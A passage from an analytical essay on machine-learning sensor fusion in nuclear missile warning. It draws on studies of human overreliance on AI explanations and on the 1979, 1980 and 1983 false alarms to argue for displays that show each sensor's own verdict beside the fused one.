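Training should help a crew use evidence that they can check. Fok and Weld stress that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like, and a warning operator knows far more about missile tracks than an online volunteer does. Expertise may also protect against bad explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. But even an operator who knew a great deal about missiles couldn't verify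 a 60/40 split by eye.

In one of the maze studies, with 114 participants, raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, and a crew has much stronger reasons to check. However, a warning operator might have only two minutes for the whole assessment, and participants in Bansal and colleagues' study took about a minute on each logic question. A comparison of tracks would have to be very quick to be useful, and the failure of the written maze directions suggests that the layout could determine whether operators compare the tracks at all.

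The machine also made frequent errors in these experiments. It was wrong on 16 percent of the reviews, 20 percent of the mazes and 35 percent of the logic questions, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A crew might see hundreds of correct assessments between errors and stop checking. But a crew also has good reason to doubt any alarm of a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever occurred, and might dismiss a real attack. Experiments that measure only overreliance can't show whether a display would make that mistake more or less likely.

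These differences make it hard to predict the size of any effect on a crew. The finding that people benefit from explanations they can quickly check seems more likely to apply to crews, because it depends on the effort of checking, which expertise reduces but doesn't remove. The results for fraud analysts provide no evidence that professional experience makes an attribution chart useful, although fraud review is very different from missile warning.

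A direct test would put trained operators in a simulator and compare a fused verdict alone with the same verdict plus an attribution bar, per-sensor verdicts or two tracks. The operators should record their own judgement before they see the verdict. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't tell whether a person relied on the machine when that person's first judgement already agreed with it.

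The test would need many operators if errors were as rare as they are in practice. If the fused verdict were wrong once in 100 trials, an operator would encounter only two errors in 200 trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 90 errors for each display, or 45 operators, even if each operator's two responses were unrelated. More frequent errors would reduce the number of operators needed, but would also teach them to expect mistakes.

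## The record of warning systems

Warning crews have had to compare a processed display with sensor data before. In November 1979 and June 1980, American displays showed Soviet attacks that no satellite or radar had detected. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled American launches that hadn't happened. None of these systems used a learned fusion model. Their computers collected and counted sensor reports and passed them on. The incidents therefore show what crews gained from direct access to each sensor's data, but not how well attribution works.

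### How sensor data reached the command posts

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, describes four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado assessed the warning data. The other three were Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, whose bombers carried nuclear weapons; the military command centre in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland.

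All four received data directly from the infrared satellites and from the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles launched from submarines. Duty officers outside NORAD could therefore see a submarine attack on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers. The other radars, including the northern ones that would detect intercontinental missiles, sent their data only to NORAD, which passed on its results.

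If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls, almost seven a day, and 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next level, a Threat Assessment Conference with senior officers, and none reached the last level, which includes the president.

The four events had different causes. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible flight path of one appeared to reach the United States, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 began in the computers that processed and distributed the data. Dual phenomenology guards against errors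 by one type of sensor, so it directly addresses only the first event.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test got into NORAD's live warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes the same attack appearing simultaneously on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The three command posts agreed only because they had all received the same false data.

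*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is the government's internal account. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the attack as false and correctly began alert procedures. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, so they noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the satellites showed no launches, although the radars, satellites and satellite data links were all working. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was false.

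By Brown's account, no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, recalled a more alarming version he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski believed the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

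Brown had reason to be reassuring, since the Soviet leader had just complained to Carter about the incident. But another account supports his main point about the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that radar sites told the warning centre they detected no attack. It adds that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had failed or the radars had detected unrelated launches.

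### June 1980: random numbers from a faulty chip

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from documents that sometimes conflict:

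| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
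| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer starts a conference call |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from post to post.

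On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 6. NORAD formally reported that there was no attack after three and a half minutes, but bomber crews had already started their engines, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for about another 13 minutes.

Direct sensor data helped officers recognise both errors quickly, but it didn't stop them from following alert procedures. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation far too generous, because NORAD had already said the data was false. It argues that operators gave much weight to a display of random numbers even though they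 had satellite and radar data showing no attack.

Opinions also differ on how dangerous the alerts were. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is a reaction to a false alarm but is far from ordering an attack.

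Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under the instructions that followed, he would usually first compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD also installed a display of its own outgoing messages, because its staff had been unable to see what the other posts were receiving.

Two of the three clues that the June 1980 US alarm was false came from its absurd numbers. In the November 1979 US alarm, the false data described a realistic attack, so officers depended much more on the sensors. A learned model's false alarm would probably look more like the 1979 one, because training teaches a model to produce plausible outputs. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that if AI had generated the screen, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the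 AI produced it.

### September 1983: an alarm from one type of sensor

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensors themselves. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how, shortly after midnight, satellites reported one American missile and then four more to an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

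Petrov judged the alarm to be false. According to Physics Today, he later said his main reason was that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. However, they could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after launch, so at first the lack of a radar detection was only weak evidence of a false alarm.

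Petrov's reasoning depended partly on knowing that the alarm came from the satellites. If a fusion model had shown him only a 98 percent probability of attack, he could not have discounted the new satellites and waited for the older radar. A good model might have returned a low probability, especially once radar should have detected the missiles and had not. But engineers can't train a model on a sensor's peculiar errors before they know about them, and the Soviet satellites had only recently entered service.

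### Three signs of confirmation in China's warning system

China now has the infrared satellites and large warning radars needed for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom doubt that it gives the practice much priority. They cite several studies by researchers with military affiliations that combine measurements from many sensors into a single output for recognising missiles, including a study from a missile test complex in Xinjiang. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried more about missed attacks than American military analysts did.

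Three kinds of evidence would suggest to them that China does require confirmation:

- Fused outputs have only an advisory or supporting role in decisions on nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms or assessments exist for each type of sensor.
- Leaders discuss the risk of false alarms more often.

They find few of these signs in Chinese publications but warn that it is hard to be confident, because China keeps the details of its warning system secret. A country could require separate assessments without publishing anything about them. Some of their evidence also points the other way. In 2021, the Chinese military's newspaper carried an expert's argument against automated retaliation, which cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

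The second sign is the most useful for designers because it concerns the warning system itself. More discussion by leaders wouldn't necessarily change what a crew sees. Treating the fused output as advisory helps only if the crew has something else to consult, and separate assessments would provide that.

Separate assessments are much easier to obtain for ballistic missiles than for other weapons. Richter and Tom point out that infrared satellites have trouble confirming radar detections of cruise missiles and bombers, which emit far less heat than ballistic missiles.

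### The case for machine learning

A crew that had to evaluate every ambiguous signal by hand could miss a real attack among them. As an indication of the workload, there were almost seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and 1980. Agahi argues that AI could process the growing volume of satellite and radar data faster and distinguish more false alarms from real launches. In 2024, for example, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. Another system might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

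Not all of these advantages require a fused verdict. A model could compare infrared signatures or check a sensor for faults using data from a single sensor. Engineers could therefore use machine learning to improve each sensor's assessment while keeping the assessments separate. Full fusion would add most when both sensors have weak signals, which is also when neither can confirm an attack by itself.

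The sensors were working during the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980, so checking for faulty sensors wouldn't have prevented them. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing warnings with the data from each sensor might have stopped the alerts. After June 1980, NORAD added a more limited check that traced each message through its preparation to make sure the output matched the input.

Machine learning also can't settle whether a real launch is an attack. Agahi notes that the answer depends on the political and military context, which a model may lack. In the Soviet exercise of March 1980, for example, the missiles were real, so infrared and radar data could have agreed even though there was no attack.

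### Current programmes and rules

In a 2026 solicitation, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought fusion software. As Military Times describes it, the software should combine video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor data and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores, which people or automated systems could then act on. It should produce results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Companies had until 24 September to respond.

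The solicitation covers space and missile threats in general, and Military Times discusses it mainly as a tool for missile defence. Speed matters more in missile defence than in nuclear attack warning, because operators must decide quickly when to fire interceptors, and a false alarm may waste an interceptor rather than start a nuclear war. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports similar hopes for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. If the same software served both missile defence and nuclear attack warning, a fused alert that suits the first could be unsuitable for the second.

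The solicitation's call for data provenance is not enough to support dual phenomenology. For that, a contract would need to require a separate assessment from each type of sensor and tests of each assessment's accuracy with the other sensor off. Military Times mentions no such requirement in its summary of the solicitation.

Some official statements on AI and nuclear weapons address who makes the decision. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that AI should not make decisions about using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should stay in control of those decisions. A person could make such a decision after seeing only a fused score, so these statements don't ensure that a crew could apply dual phenomenology.

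### What a crew would need to see

Based on this record, a display for checking a fused assessment would need four kinds of information:

- Each sensor's own verdict, from a model or process that receives only that sensor's data.
- The health of each sensor, and whether it could have detected the missile yet.
- The fused verdict.
- The fused model's score with each sensor removed.

The table shows invented readings for three events with the same fused verdict. In the last event, simulated satellite and radar data entered the fused model, much as test data entered NORAD's system in 1979. The per-sensor models receive their data by separate paths.

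| Reading | Both sensors detect an attack | Radar can't detect the missile yet | Test data enters the fused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared's own verdict | 97% | 97% | 1% |
| Radar's own verdict | 96% | No data | 1% |
| Infrared health and view | Working, clear | Working, clear | Working, clear |
| Radar health and view | Working, in range | Working, below horizon | Working, in range |
| Fused verdict | 98% | 98% | 98% |
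| Fused score without infrared | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| Fused score without radar | 96% | 98% | 96% |

The fused scores are identical in the first and last events. Removing each sensor in turn would make the test data look like a well-confirmed attack, because the fused model received false data for both sensors. Only the per-sensor verdicts reveal the error, because their data takes a different path from the fused model's. If the test data had entered before the paths divided, every line would have indicated an attack.

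Interpreting the absence of a detection requires information about the sensor's health. In 1979, officers knew that the satellites and radars were working, so the lack of detections was strong evidence against an attack. In the table's middle event, the lack of a radar detection is no evidence either way.

Scores with a sensor removed matter less than the separate verdicts, but they can reveal a problem in the fused model. If radar's own verdict were 96 percent while the fused model returned 2 percent from radar alone, the fused model might not be using the radar data, or it might need both sensors to report an attack. Engineers should find out which before deployment. During an alarm, the crew could simply note that the two models gave different results for the radar data.

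### Computing time and the minutes available

Computing these results would take little of the time available. A fused model with two sensors needs at most four runs, and the separate models need one each. If every run took the full five seconds that the solicitation allows for new results, the six runs would take 30 seconds in sequence or about five in parallel. CMA, which searches for edits that change the verdict, needs 45 to 71 seconds per explanation, so it would fit less easily.

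Most of the delay would come from waiting for the second sensor. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. According to the National Security Archive, infrared satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, and the older northern radars gave about 15. A crew might therefore have to wait 10 to 15 minutes between the first infrared report and the first radar track. One early system gave only three to seven minutes of warning of missiles launched from submarines near the coast, which would leave much less time for each step.

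People would also need time to compare the readings. In 1979, officers took up to a minute to notice anomalies and up to six minutes to reach an official conclusion. The fictional warning operator described earlier has less than two minutes, which might be enough to compare two verdicts but probably not seven lines of numbers. Designers could show the separate verdicts and sensor health next to the fused verdict, and highlight the other scores only when they conflict. They would need to test this layout with operators, because people in experiments often accepted wrong answers despite having explanations.

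### Why two verdicts may share a cause

Two sensors that report separately can still be wrong for the same reason. One possible link between them is cueing, in which a detection by one sensor determines where another looks. If a satellite reports a launch, a radar can concentrate on the part of the sky where the missile should appear, which helps it find a real missile sooner. But if the radar also accepts weaker echoes there, a false satellite alarm makes a false radar track more likely.

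In the earlier example, two sensors each give a convincing false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors were unrelated, the false alarms would coincide about once in 2,700 years. If cueing raised the chance of a false radar track after a satellite alarm to 1 in 50, they would coincide about once in 137 years. A crew would see the same two reports in either case. The display could show whether the radar found the object by itself or after a cue, and engineers could use the same threshold for accepting cued and uncued tracks.

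Shared training data can lead two models to make the same mistakes even if they have no connection during an alarm. Engineers might train one model on infrared data and another on radar data from the same set of simulated launches. If the set included too few civilian rockets, both models might mistake one for an attack, since it has a hot plume and climbs on a path that can resemble a missile's. Engineers could test both models on events that aren't attacks and count how often they fail together. Different teams could also build a separate set of simulations for each model, although they might make the same assumptions about how an enemy would attack.

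After the second alert in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Separating data paths in this way would protect per-sensor verdicts from a single faulty chip or program, but not from an enemy who fed false data into both paths. Hart and Goldwater also warn that stray false data might come before a real attack and leave the crew confused when the attack began. A crew that found a fault in the fused display would therefore have to keep watching each sensor's own data.
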